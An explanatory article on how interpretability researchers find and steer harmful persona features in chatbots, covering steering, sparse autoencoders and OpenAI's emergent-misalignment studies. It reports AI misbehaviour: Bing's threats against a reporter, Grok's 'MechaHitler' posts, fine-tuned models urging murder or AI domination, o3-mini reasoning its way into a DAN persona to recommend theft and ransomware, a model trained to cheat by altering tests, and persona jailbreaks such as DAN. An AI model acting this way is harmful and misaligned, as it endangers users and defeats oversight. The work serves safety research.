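# Detecting and steering harmful persona features in chatbots

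## How a chatbot's internal activity is read and changed

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. While the network runs, it turns the text into long lists of numbers. Some patterns in those numbers correlate with traits that a reader would recognise in the chatbot's answers, such as malice or flattery. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, have found ways to measure these patterns and to strengthen or weaken them while the model is running. With reliable versions of these methods, a developer could look for a harmful character inside the model before users encounter it.

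Users have met such characters more than once. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. When a reporter for the Associated Press asked about its past mistakes, its replies became hostile. They included denials of the errors, a threat to expose the reporter for spreading falsehoods, comparisons of the reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and a claim linking the reporter to a murder in the 1990s. The hostile character became known as Sydney, the chat mode's internal code name. Kevin Roose, a columnist for the New York Times, was "deeply unsettled" by his own chat, as Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune. According to Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior*, Microsoft blamed sessions of 15 or more questions and the model's tendency to reply in the tone of the questions, but the Associated Press reporter had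 received hostile replies after only a handful. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab", though Fortune (2023) found that an earlier version had apparently treated a user in India in much the same way months before.

The second case is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that posts publicly on the social network X. Over a weekend in July 2025, xAI changed Grok's system prompt, the instructions an operator places before every conversation. The new text told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. By that Tuesday, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler" and naming Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI removed the instruction the same day. The company later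 blamed an outdated instruction that had made Grok mirror the tone of other people's posts, and said the underlying language model was not at fault, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The two accounts differ on which sentences were responsible, but both attribute the behavior to the instructions. If that is right, a few lines of text were enough to bring out a character that the network's training had already made possible.

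A persona here is a character with consistent traits that the model can speak as. A harmful persona is one whose traits work against people: malice, deceit, or sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the truth). One bad answer does not make a persona, because the trait has to recur across largely unrelated questions. The field has no settled definition. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* that researchers use the word interchangeably with traits, roles and characters. In place of a definition, their paper uses a plain-language description of the disposition and a rubric for scoring how strongly an answer shows it. This defines a persona by behaviour, and finding out whether anything inside the model corresponds to it requires some knowledge of the model's internals.

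### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it looks up a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. The numbers the model computes at one layer for one token are called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta (anyone can download its trained parameters), has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token.

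Each layer has two parts, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe in their survey of the field. The attention part consists of many attention heads working side by side. A head compares the current token with the earlier ones, gives each of them a weight, and carries information over from them in proportion to the weights. This is how the activation for "it" can come to hold information about the noun that "it" stands for. The feed-forward part works on one token at a time and transforms what has arrived there. Neither part overwrites the activation. Each adds its output to what is already present:

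new activation = old activation + attention output + feed-forward output

This running total is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Because the residual stream is a sum, whatever an early layer adds to it stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. An experimenter can also add a vector between layers, and the later layers will process it just as they process the output of the model's own parts.

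Activations have a geometry too. A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a fixed vector in that space is a direction. One can ask how far any given activation extends along it. A feature is a pattern in the activations that appears to stand for something a person can name, and most of the methods here assume that a feature corresponds to a direction. (Some researchers doubt that directions are good guides to how a model works.)

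### From predicting text to playing the Assistant

Developers train a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text by many kinds of writers, including novelists, lawyers, forum trolls and advice columnists. To predict all of them well, it has to learn something about how each kind writes.

The result, a base model, continues text and has no fixed speaker. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model correctly supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, an internet gambling law and the properties of the calendar year 2009. It didn't stop after the name because it was continuing text rather than answering a question.

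Post-training turns the pretrained model into one that can converse. Lambert divides it into three kinds. Instruction fine-tuning shows the model examples of requests with good responses, which teaches it the request-and-response format. Preference fine-tuning then adjusts the model towards responses that people, or models standing in for them, rate more highly. Finally, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rewards the model for answers that a program can confirm are correct, as in mathematics and code. The resulting chatbot speaks by default as the Assistant, the helpful persona its developer trained it to adopt.

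Traits that a model learns during pretraining seem to persist after later training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues took directions for traits such as evil from published mid-pretraining snapshots of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and found that the same directions still changed the behaviour of the finished chat model.

### Three ways to find a feature

**Difference of means.** The simplest method compares two sets of answers. A researcher gets the model to produce text that shows a trait and text that shows its opposite, averages the activations within each set, and subtracts:

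v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

A direction found this way for one trait is called a persona vector. To find one, Moskvoretskii and colleagues wrote pairs of descriptions of a man named Alex, one malicious and one kind, in five phrasings. They combined these with 20 unfinished situations, such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, and had the model continue each text. A second language model scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 50 on both. They then averaged the model's activations at a single layer over the words it generated.

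Subtraction removes whatever the two sets have in common, such as English grammar and the subject of wallets, but keeps all other differences between them, including ones the researcher didn't intend. The malicious descriptions of Alex are melodramatic (one has him moving pieces on a chessboard of suffering), so a direction for evil built from them may partly be a direction for melodrama. The choice of text does affect the direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues derived the evil direction from character descriptions, from dialogues and from short stories. All three versions could make the model's output more malicious, but the cosine similarity between any two was below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

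**Probes.** A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations. The researcher collects activations with labels, say "hostile" and "not hostile", and fits a set of weights w and an offset b so that the score

s = w · h + b

comes out high for one label and low for the other, where h is the activation and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. The language model itself stays frozen. Fitting probes at every layer shows where in the stack a property becomes easiest to read. Difference of means takes whatever separates the two averages, while a probe searches for the weights that best sort the examples. That usually makes it more accurate on data like its training data, and it also lets the probe exploit any accident of the data that happens to help.

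**Sparse autoencoders.** Both methods so far need someone to decide in advance which trait to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. The problem it addresses is that a network appears to represent many more features than it has neurons, the individual units of its feed-forward parts, by packing them in as directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other. A single neuron therefore responds to several unrelated things. An SAE is a second, separate network that tries to unpack the mixture. Its encoder converts an activation h into a much longer list a, in which nearly all entries are zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original activation from that list:

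a = f(h · W_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = a · W_dec + b_dec

Here the W's are tables of weights, the b's are offsets, and f is a function that sets weak entries to zero. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of a)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, which penalizes lost information. The right-hand term penalizes many or large entries in a, and λ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error. Each entry of a is called a latent, and its row in the decoder table is a direction in the model's activation space. Ideally, the SAE turns an activation of thousands of numbers with mixed meanings into a short list of active latents, each with one meaning.

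In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o. It enforces sparsity by keeping only the 64 strongest latents for each token, about 0.003% of the total, rather than by adding a penalty term. They trained it on activations from about 136 billion tokens of pretraining text and then applied it to the finished chat model, on the theory that the important concepts form during pretraining.

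The meaning of a latent is still open to interpretation. Researchers look up the passages on which it is most active and write a label, often starting from a language model's draft. Wang and colleagues note that the tokens with the highest activation are often not the ones a reader would pick out as telling. Zhang and colleagues report that some latents never activate, that broad features can absorb narrower ones, and that the rebuilt activation never exactly matches the original, so the SAE may describe a slightly different model from the one people use. Each layer also needs its own SAE, which takes a lot of computation.

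Probing goes back to at least 2017, but the papers that established steering and SAEs for language models date from 2023 and 2024.

### Changing an activation: the arithmetic

Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the operations. Suppose that a model's activations average (2.6, 1.8, 0) over answers that show a trait and (2, 1, 0) over answers that do not. The difference of means is

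v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

and its length is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, which makes it a unit vector. Now take a new activation h = (2, 1, 0). Its projection on v, the distance that it extends in that direction, is

h · v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 2

h's projection of 2 means little without a comparison. The average projection is 3 for answers with the trait and 2 for answers without it, so h looks like an ordinary answer without the trait.

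Steering means changing the activation along the direction while the model runs. Adding 3v gives

h + 3v = (2 + 1.8, 1 + 2.4, 0) = (3.8, 3.4, 0)

with a projection of 3.8 × 0.6 + 3.4 × 0.8 = 5. The steered activation now extends further along v than a typical answer with the trait, which stands at 3. Strong steering tends to do this. It can push the model into territory that it never reaches on its own, and later layers may make nonsense of what they receive.

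Ablation removes the entire component along v. Subtracting 2v leaves (0.8, −0.6, 0), whose projection onto v is 0. A projection of 0 is also unusual in this example, since answers without the trait average 2, so researchers sometimes set the component to its average value instead of zero.

A control helps show that the direction of the push matters, not just its size. Adding 3u, where u = (0, 0, 1) is another unit vector, gives (2, 1, 3). This point is just as far from h, but its projection on v is still 2 because u is perpendicular to v. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any random direction is nearly perpendicular to v.

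### What a model carries and what it uses

In a real model the experimenter adds the vector at one chosen layer and repeats this for every token. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, write the step as

h′ = h + α d

where d is the direction of one SAE latent and α is the strength. A negative α steers away from the feature. The right size for α depends on how large the activations are to begin with, and that varies between models and even between stages of training the same model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore express it as a fraction of the typical length of an activation at that layer. For evil, sycophancy and rudeness in the OLMo-3 base model they used a fraction of 0.5, and for humour 0.3. The toy example is violent by comparison: h has a length of about 2.24, so adding 3v amounts to a fraction of roughly 1.3.

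Interventions like this are necessary because a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. As Zhang and colleagues put it, "Decodability is not causality". For example, a probe on the activations of a chatbot that answers complaints could almost certainly tell angry customers from calm ones, because angry customers use different words and the model has to represent those words somehow. But the anger might have no effect on the reply, since the information could be present in the residual stream without any later layer using it.

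Ablation tests whether the model relies on a direction by removing the information it carries. If the replies to angry customers stay the same, the model was not relying on that direction, or it had another copy of the information elsewhere. Steering tests whether adding more of the feature is enough to produce the behaviour. Even if it is, a large enough push might produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model never uses without steering.

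Patching stays closer to the model's normal operation, because it uses only activations that the model has computed. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs and copies activations from one run into the other. Zhang and colleagues explain it through a 2022 experiment on a factual question, in which the model should complete a sentence about the Space Needle with "Seattle". The experimenters first added random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" fell sharply. They then restored the original activations, one layer and one token at a time, and measured how much of the lost probability came back. Most of the recovery came from feed-forward parts in earlier layers at the landmark's tokens, and from attention in later layers at the last token of the sentence. The model apparently retrieved the fact at the landmark's tokens and then carried it to the last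 token.

The same design works for a persona. One run could have a system prompt that asks for a cruel character, and the other an ordinary prompt. Researchers would copy activations from the first run into the second to find which ones turn the ordinary answer cruel. The drawback is that every combination of layer and token needs a separate run.

### Judges, coherence and controls

All these tests require deciding whether the model's answers have changed. Experiments produce far too many answers for people to read, so researchers use another language model, called a judge, to grade them. Vetter and colleagues ask each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, roughly how far it is from being harmful, and again for coherence. The misalignment rate is the share of the 240 answers that score below 30 on alignment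 and above 50 on coherence. The incoherence rate is the share that score below 50 on coherence. A single answer changes a rate by 0.42 percentage points, so very small differences between rates aren't meaningful.

Wang and colleagues use a different set of 44 questions and a stricter standard. They count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promotes illegal or unethical acts. An answer that merely expresses a wish for more power does not count. They also read a sample of the high-scoring answers themselves before calling a model misaligned. Percentages from the two papers are therefore not comparable, even where both use the word "misalignment".

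The checks on how far to trust a judge have so far been fairly easy to pass. In the study by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, two people agreed with the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, 91% of the time about which of two texts showed more of a trait. But the researchers had picked pairs in which the judge scored one text below 20 and the other above 70, so these were the easy cases. It is more reassuring that a judge from another company, DeepSeek, led to nearly the same directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.93 for each trait.

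Coherence needs its own score because steering damages language. In one steered continuation from the same study, Alex advised someone on how to influence people without their knowledge. His advice was to kill them, and the text then moved on to a man just out of prison, an old friend with a gun and the arrival of the police. The judge gave it 91 for evil and 19 for coherence. Counting such text as a success would reward excessive steering, since a strong enough push in many directions will produce something lurid. Wang and colleagues therefore increase the strength for each latent only while the incoherence rate stays at or below 10%, and Vetter and colleagues adopt the same limit. This limit is a convention, and it still allows nonsense in one answer out of ten, which is too much for a commercial product.

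The last safeguard is to repeat the whole procedure with control directions that should have no effect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built two kinds. The first was a random vector, applied at the same layer and strength as the real direction. For the second, they took the texts used to compute the real direction, randomly reassigned the labels "with the trait" and "without it", and computed the difference of means again. This shuffled control is the harder test because it uses the same texts, so it would reveal any effect that came from the material in general. Across four traits and five stages of training, the real directions changed the trait scores three to ten times as much as the controls did. The controls sometimes had an effect too. For sycophancy, they mostly lowered the score, which is a reason to measure a control's effect before assuming it is zero.

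Vetter and colleagues ran a similar test on their SAE features. They were studying emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. They chose features by their labels, such as jailbreaking (getting a model to drop its restrictions), sarcasm and manipulation. For comparison, they drew 50 features per model at random from the 200 whose activity had risen most during that training, and steered with both sets at several strengths. At the best strength within the incoherence limit, the chosen features produced average misalignment rates of 4.63% in Gemma 2 9B, 2.22% in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.28% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.06%, 0.06% and 0.20% for the random features. The labels therefore helped to identify features that cause misalignment, but only about a fifth of the chosen features produced any emergent misalignment.

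## The view that harmful traits come from specific features

Researchers at OpenAI trace a chatbot's harmful behaviour to characters it learned during pretraining, when the text it had to predict included the words of villains, swindlers and satirists along with everyone else's. In their account, features inside the model come to represent some of these characters. If a developer later trains the model on bad examples, even on one narrow subject, the training strengthens the features of a character who would give such answers, and the model also picks up that character's other habits. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests asking, about any training task, what kind of person would be good at it and what that person would do in other situations.

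The account is an attempt to explain emergent misalignment, which surprised researchers when the first results appeared in February 2025.

### Insecure code and its side effects

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each example paired a request for programming help with an answer that contained a security hole and didn't mention it. In one, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also gives everyone on the computer permission to change the copy.

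After this training, the model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new cases, as expected. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. When a user complained about a husband, it suggested hiring a hitman, and when a user asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it said that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of test questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The figure for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same training was about 50%.

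The control experiments matter most for the OpenAI account. Training on secure code did not produce the effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. The insecure code was identical in both versions, so the code alone can't be the cause. But the classroom version implied a helpful assistant, while the original implied a careless or treacherous one. Betley and colleagues concluded that the assistant's apparent intent matters, as well as the content of its answers.

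"Emergent Misalignment" also compared the insecure-code models with models given ordinary jailbreak training. The jailbroken models complied with harmful requests but didn't show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models still refused most openly harmful requests, but they gave harmful responses to people who hadn't asked for them.

Not every model reacts this way. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently across repeated training runs in only 2 of 12 open models, and the effect was concentrated in the largest ones. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared versions of GPT-4o with different amounts of pretraining and found that misalignment generally rose with scale, once the models were large enough to give coherent answers. The format of the question also matters. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on number sequences generated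 by a model instructed to be evil, which included many numbers such as 666 and 911. The resulting misalignment was strongest when a test question had the same format as the training examples.

### Why bad examples would favour a bad character

A toy calculation shows how a narrow lesson could have such broad effects. Suppose that a model's answers are a mixture of two characters:

P(answer) = P(helpful) × P(answer | helpful) + P(malicious) × P(answer | malicious)

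Suppose the helpful character has a weight of 99% and the malicious one 1%. An insecure piece of code has a probability of 0.01 if the helpful character is writing and 0.5 if the malicious one is. Fine-tuning has to make insecure code more likely. It could teach the helpful character thousands of details of how to write it, or it could shift weight to the malicious character, who writes it already. By Bayes' rule, one insecure answer raises the malicious character's weight from 1% to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. The malicious character isn't specific to programming, so the model's answers on other subjects, such as marriage, change too.

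Real training makes many small adjustments rather than applying Bayes' rule, but the adjustments are largest for whatever raises the probability of the examples fastest. However, this account can't predict which character will gain from training, because that depends on which characters the model has learned and how well each fits the examples. An incompetent programmer would also write insecure code, for instance, and a model that took on that character would be useless rather than malicious. Evidence for the account therefore has to come from inside the model.

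### From nine datasets to ten latents

Wang and colleagues began by making additional misaligned models. Besides using insecure code, they had GPT-4o write user questions in eight areas of advice: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. Each area had 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. In one example, a user reports nosebleeds after visits to the sauna. The obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna, and the subtly wrong one recommends a daily low dose of aspirin beforehand, which sounds informed but would make the bleeding worse.

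Training on wrong advice in any of the eight areas produced broad misalignment, and training on correct advice produced none. In the four areas for which the paper gives detailed figures, between 56% and 71% of answers were misaligned, compared with about 20% after training on insecure code. Subtle errors produced slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Results were much the same for a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so the effect doesn't depend on safety training having gone wrong.

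Reinforcement learning also produced broad misalignment, which is more direct evidence for this view. Fine-tuning examples might pass on a bad character through their wording, since another model wrote them under instructions to be wrong. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for bad advice or vulnerable code. In several areas it became broadly misaligned, though less so than a version with no safety training. Because a score carries very little information, the model probably already had some representation of the general malice that training brought out.

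To find that representation, Wang and colleagues used model diffing, a comparison of the internal activity of a model before and after training. They ran the original GPT-4o and a fine-tuned copy on the same test conversations, passed the activations through their sparse autoencoder, and computed for each latent i

change(i) = mean activity of i after fine-tuning − mean activity of i before

They averaged each latent's increase over the nine models trained on insecure code or obviously wrong advice, and numbered the latents by rank. Latent #10 therefore has the tenth-largest average increase.

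An increase doesn't show that a latent causes anything, so the researchers tested latents by steering. The SAE has 2.1 million latents, too many to test individually, so they took the top 1,000 and steered the original GPT-4o with each, at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation. They kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment and tried each at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, choosing the highest strength that kept incoherence within their 10% limit. This left ten latents. As a further check, they steered the nine misaligned models the opposite way, and misalignment fell.

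| Latent | Label | Misaligned answers when GPT-4o is steered with it |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | 57% |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | 43% |
| #31 | Sarcasm and satire | 38% |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | 23% |
| #340 | "What not to do" | 15% |
| #274 | Conflict in fiction | 9% |
| #401 | Miscellaneous fiction and narration | 8% |
| #249 | Understatement | 7% |
| #269 | Scathing review | 6% |
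| #573 | First-person narrative | 6% |

None of the nine latents that rose more than #10 made the list, so the size of the change is a poor guide to what matters. Two members of the same team later tried a better way of choosing candidates. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, took one misaligned model and collected pairs of answers to the same question, one harmful and one harmless. For every latent they estimated how much less likely the harmful answer would become if they set the activation's component along that latent's direction to its average value. The estimate for one token is

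δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

where a is the activation, ā the average activation, d the latent's direction, and g the gradient, which measures how the penalty for failing to predict the answer changes when the activation changes slightly. A latent scores high only if it is unusually active and its activity makes the answer likelier. Subtracting the score for the harmless answer removes what the two answers share. The top 100 latents by this measure included more that could steer misalignment than the top 100 by change in activity.

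### The toxic persona and the sarcastic ones

Latent #10 is most active on the speech of morally dubious characters. The pretraining passages that activate it most strongly include a transcript of captured German airmen laughing about their attacks on England. OpenAI also gives a fan fiction scene in which a character schemes to trap the hero into marriage, and another scene in which a man demonstrates his supposedly infallible system for seducing women. In all of these passages, the surrounding text marks the speaker as bad.

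In conversations with the chat model, the same latent is most active on jailbreaks, particularly those that ask the model to play an unrestricted character. The best known is DAN ("Do Anything Now"). Wang and colleagues tested this on 15,000 jailbreak prompts from the internet and 15,000 harmless instructions. The latent's peak activity is higher on a random persona jailbreak than on a random harmless prompt 96% of the time. It is higher on a persona jailbreak than on one that uses another trick, such as a claim to be doing historical research, 93% of the time. The second result is the best evidence for calling #10 a persona, because a latent for harmful subject matter would presumably distinguish less between the two kinds of jailbreak.

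Steering GPT-4o towards #10 brings out what the researchers call a comically evil character. The steered model's answer to an offer of one wish is power over the lives of all people, and its design for a religion includes ritual sacrifice. Steering the misaligned models away from #10 almost eliminated misalignment in those trained on insecure code but left a good deal of it in those trained on bad legal advice. OpenAI calls steering a "blunt instrument" because, at strengths that produce misalignment, answers sometimes become incoherent or stop abruptly.

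The next four latents all relate to sarcasm. Latent #89 is active on long stretches of mock advice, such as yoga instructions to crash to the mat and land on the neck. Latent #31 is associated with descriptions of other people's sarcasm, and #55 with sarcastic remarks by characters in stories. Their directions are more similar than those of random latents, but not identical. A joker who recommends the opposite of common sense would write much the same text as a bad adviser, so the toy calculation would also give such a character extra weight.

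Different kinds of bad advice also strengthen different latents. Training on obviously wrong answers strengthens latents #31 and #55, and the resulting models give satirical or absurd replies to 4–14% of a wider set of questions. Training on subtly wrong answers strengthens #249, the latent for understatement, and the resulting models give such replies to only 0–3% of the questions. Wang and colleagues trained only one model per dataset for this comparison, so it is suggestive at most.

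However, Wang and colleagues found no single latent whose pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any fine-tuned model. Models fine-tuned on bad advice give factually wrong answers between 61% and 92% of the time on questions that test for them. GPT-4o steered with #10, the toxic character, gives no wrong answers on these questions, although it recommends illegal acts in 54% of the relevant cases. So "the harmful persona" is probably shorthand for a mixture, and what the ten latents contribute to it is only partly known.

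The word "persona" may also be too narrow. Dupre la Tour and Mossing ran their method on a second model, which tended to endorse users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The same latent ranked first for both models. It raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable agreement by 40%, more than any other latent they tested. They named it the "provocative" feature because it is most active on heated political argument and steering with it makes the model inflammatory. That sounds like a tone that several characters could share. The researchers don't have an explanation for why one direction would make a model both more hostile and more inclined to agree.

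Similar features exist in other models. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) reports a latent in Llama-3.1-8B that was active on requests for an evil DAN, found without knowledge of OpenAI's work. Others have since repeated Wang and colleagues' approach in four open models.

### Does training reward the character directly?

On this account, the harmful features grow because they make the bad examples more likely. Wang and colleagues tested this without any fine-tuning. They steered the original GPT-4o towards feature #10 and measured its loss on each dataset. Loss is the penalty that training is designed to reduce, and it is larger when the model gives the example answers a low probability. Steering lowered the loss on every set of incorrect advice and raised it on almost every set of correct advice.

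This is the most direct support for the proposed mechanism, since it shows that strengthening the toxic persona would already lower the loss at the start of training. Developers might also be able to use the test to screen datasets before training. The change in loss distinguished bad datasets from good ones fairly well, and more accurately when the researchers averaged it over 6,000 examples than when they used single examples. But the test shows only that strengthening latent #10 would lower the loss. Other changes might lower it as much or more, and Wang and colleagues say it remains unclear how fine-tuning activates the latent.

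o3-mini's written reasoning provides a different kind of evidence. Before reinforcement learning that rewarded insecure code, the model often noted in its reasoning that it was answering as ChatGPT. After this training, a version without safety training mentioned "a bad boy persona" while reasoning about a question on gender roles, then gave a sexist reply. When another user needed money quickly, the original model listed freelance work and paid surveys. The retrained model considered similar ideas, then reasoned that it could present ChatGPT as DAN, and recommended theft, phishing and ransomware. Other reasoning texts mentioned "AntiGPT" or an "edgy persona".

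Models rewarded for bad advice made such mentions more often than the original model or models rewarded for good advice, but still in fewer than one in ten reasoning texts. Reasoning texts are also not a direct record of the model's computation, and a model that saw many jailbreaks in pretraining may simply write "DAN" where it is about to break a rule. The examples are still some evidence, because they were found without a sparse autoencoder or a steering experiment and they name the kind of character that #10 is active on.

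### An early warning

If harmful features drive misalignment, a developer could monitor them during training. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the change in #10 perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models across all nine subjects. For the top latents, activity on a single test question was usually enough to tell the two groups apart. The perfect score is less impressive because the researchers had chosen #10 by studying some of these same models. However, the models trained on subtly wrong advice were not used in the ranking, and they were also classified correctly.

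The activity of latent #10 also rose before the behaviour changed. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. The behavioural test detected misalignment when about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. At 5%, the test score was still zero, but the latent's activity had already risen substantially. In these runs, the rise was therefore an early warning of the misalignment that appeared with larger shares of bad data.

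A second example involves a fault that the researchers had not used to find the latent. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tasks, such as altering or skipping the tests meant to check the code. The resulting model was more deceptive and more likely to remove safety checks on some tests, but it scored 0% on the standard test for misalignment, so a developer relying on that test would have missed the problem. Latent #10 was more active in this model than in a comparison model, though less active than in the broadly misaligned models.

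### Undoing the damage with a few good examples

Emergent misalignment was easy to reverse, at least by the usual measure. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on insecure code, which gave misaligned answers 17.7% of the time, and trained it on secure code. After 30 steps, or 120 examples, the rate fell to 0.1%, which came from one ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice lowered the rate to 0.5% in 35 steps, even though the model had never been trained on wrong health advice. They call this emergent re-alignment.

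The account predicts this recovery, because if bad examples shift weight to a harmful character, good examples on any subject should shift it back. The activity of feature #10 fell along with the misalignment. But the recovery was less complete than the headline figures suggest. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. In the model that recovered through health advice, #10 stayed above its starting level. That model also wrote insecure code more often than the one that recovered through secure code. Wang and colleagues suspect that good examples from another subject mostly suppress the spread of the bad behaviour and leave in place the behaviour the model was first trained on.

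A later paper, *Conditional misalignment* (2026), supports that suspicion. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, more than 80 times as many as Wang and colleagues had needed. The models then did much better on standard tests, but GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers with low probability when a system prompt about coding made the conversation resemble the insecure-code training. On this account, the harmful character had become rare in ordinary conversation but remained available in the setting where the model had learned to use it.

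*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions whether re-alignment is as fast as it seems. In its experiments, too, the models at first appeared to recover almost immediately. But after the researchers evened out superficial differences in the training texts while keeping their meaning, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Some of the apparent ease of re-alignment may therefore come from the style of the good examples. The paper also suggests that the misalignment itself may partly reflect such superficial differences, in which case it would be wrong to describe it as a stable change of character. The loss experiment with #10 is evidence against the strongest version of that claim, but nobody has yet repeated it on data with the superficial differences removed.

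### A favourable case

Wang and colleagues knew in advance what misbehaviour they were looking for and had a test that brought it out, which they call an unfair advantage. They used the test both to rank the latents and to see which ones caused harm. Someone investigating an unfamiliar model might not have such a test or know what to test for.

The researchers also tried ranking the latents by change in activity using only the fine-tuning examples. Latent #10 came 58th and the three main sarcasm latents were also in the top 100, so someone reading through the labels might have noticed them. Two of the other ten latents fell outside the top 1,000. The researchers don't know how well the second step, finding out which latents cause harm, would work without a known harm to measure.

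The data were also favourable, because a language model had written the bad advice to order. When Wang and colleagues instead used faulty answers written by people, such as wrong solutions to mathematics problems and vulnerable code from public repositories, misalignment appeared mainly in models that had also become incoherent. Bad data caused only slightly more misalignment than good data, and #10 was not very active. The researchers think this is a separate effect, in which garbled answers sometimes happen to sound malicious. They may be right, but the best evidence for the toxic persona still comes from artificial datasets, and a detector based on #10 could miss misalignment from other sources. The researchers also warn that their quick cure may not work on other types of misalignment.

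### The features that training suppresses

All of this work looked at latents whose activity had risen. In December 2025, in *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the same OpenAI team examined the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most after training on bad advice, numbered from #-1 downwards. The researchers steered the misaligned models towards each latent to see whether restoring its activity would restore good behaviour.

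It did for several, and most of the ten strongest latents involve answering questions or giving advice. One is active at the start of an answer in a list of questions and answers, another on risk assessments and planning, and another on supportive advice between peers. These are roughly the habits that post-training gives the Assistant. A few fit less well, including a latent for sad news and one for legal and financial jargon, so the researchers are choosing a theme for a mixed group.

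The activity of latent #-1 fell more than that of any other latent, and restoring it had the largest effect. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested and kept incoherence below 1%, whereas every other latent that reduced misalignment made the models less coherent. In pretraining text, it is most active on practical explanations for consumers. In chats, it is most active on the marker that opens each assistant turn, where no other latent is as active. Steering against it made answers whimsical and abstract, while steering towards it made them clear and practical. The researchers call it the "assistant persona" feature.

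Most of these latents work in only one direction. Steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona makes it malicious, but steering it away from the most effective assistant latent usually doesn't. The researchers conclude that the harmful features drive misalignment while the assistant features protect against it. Developers could therefore suppress the harmful features or restore the protective ones. In these tests, the most effective single latent was a protective one.

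The result also changes the original account, in which bad training strengthened a harmful character already present in the model. In the revised account, the helpful character must also weaken, and OpenAI speculates that this happens whenever a model learns a new persona, harmful or not. If so, a model might become easier to push into harmful behavior simply because the Assistant had weakened, before any particular harmful character had strengthened. Other researchers start from that possibility and look for a single direction, the "Assistant Axis", that measures how far a chatbot has moved from its default character.

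## The view that harm begins when a chatbot leaves its default character

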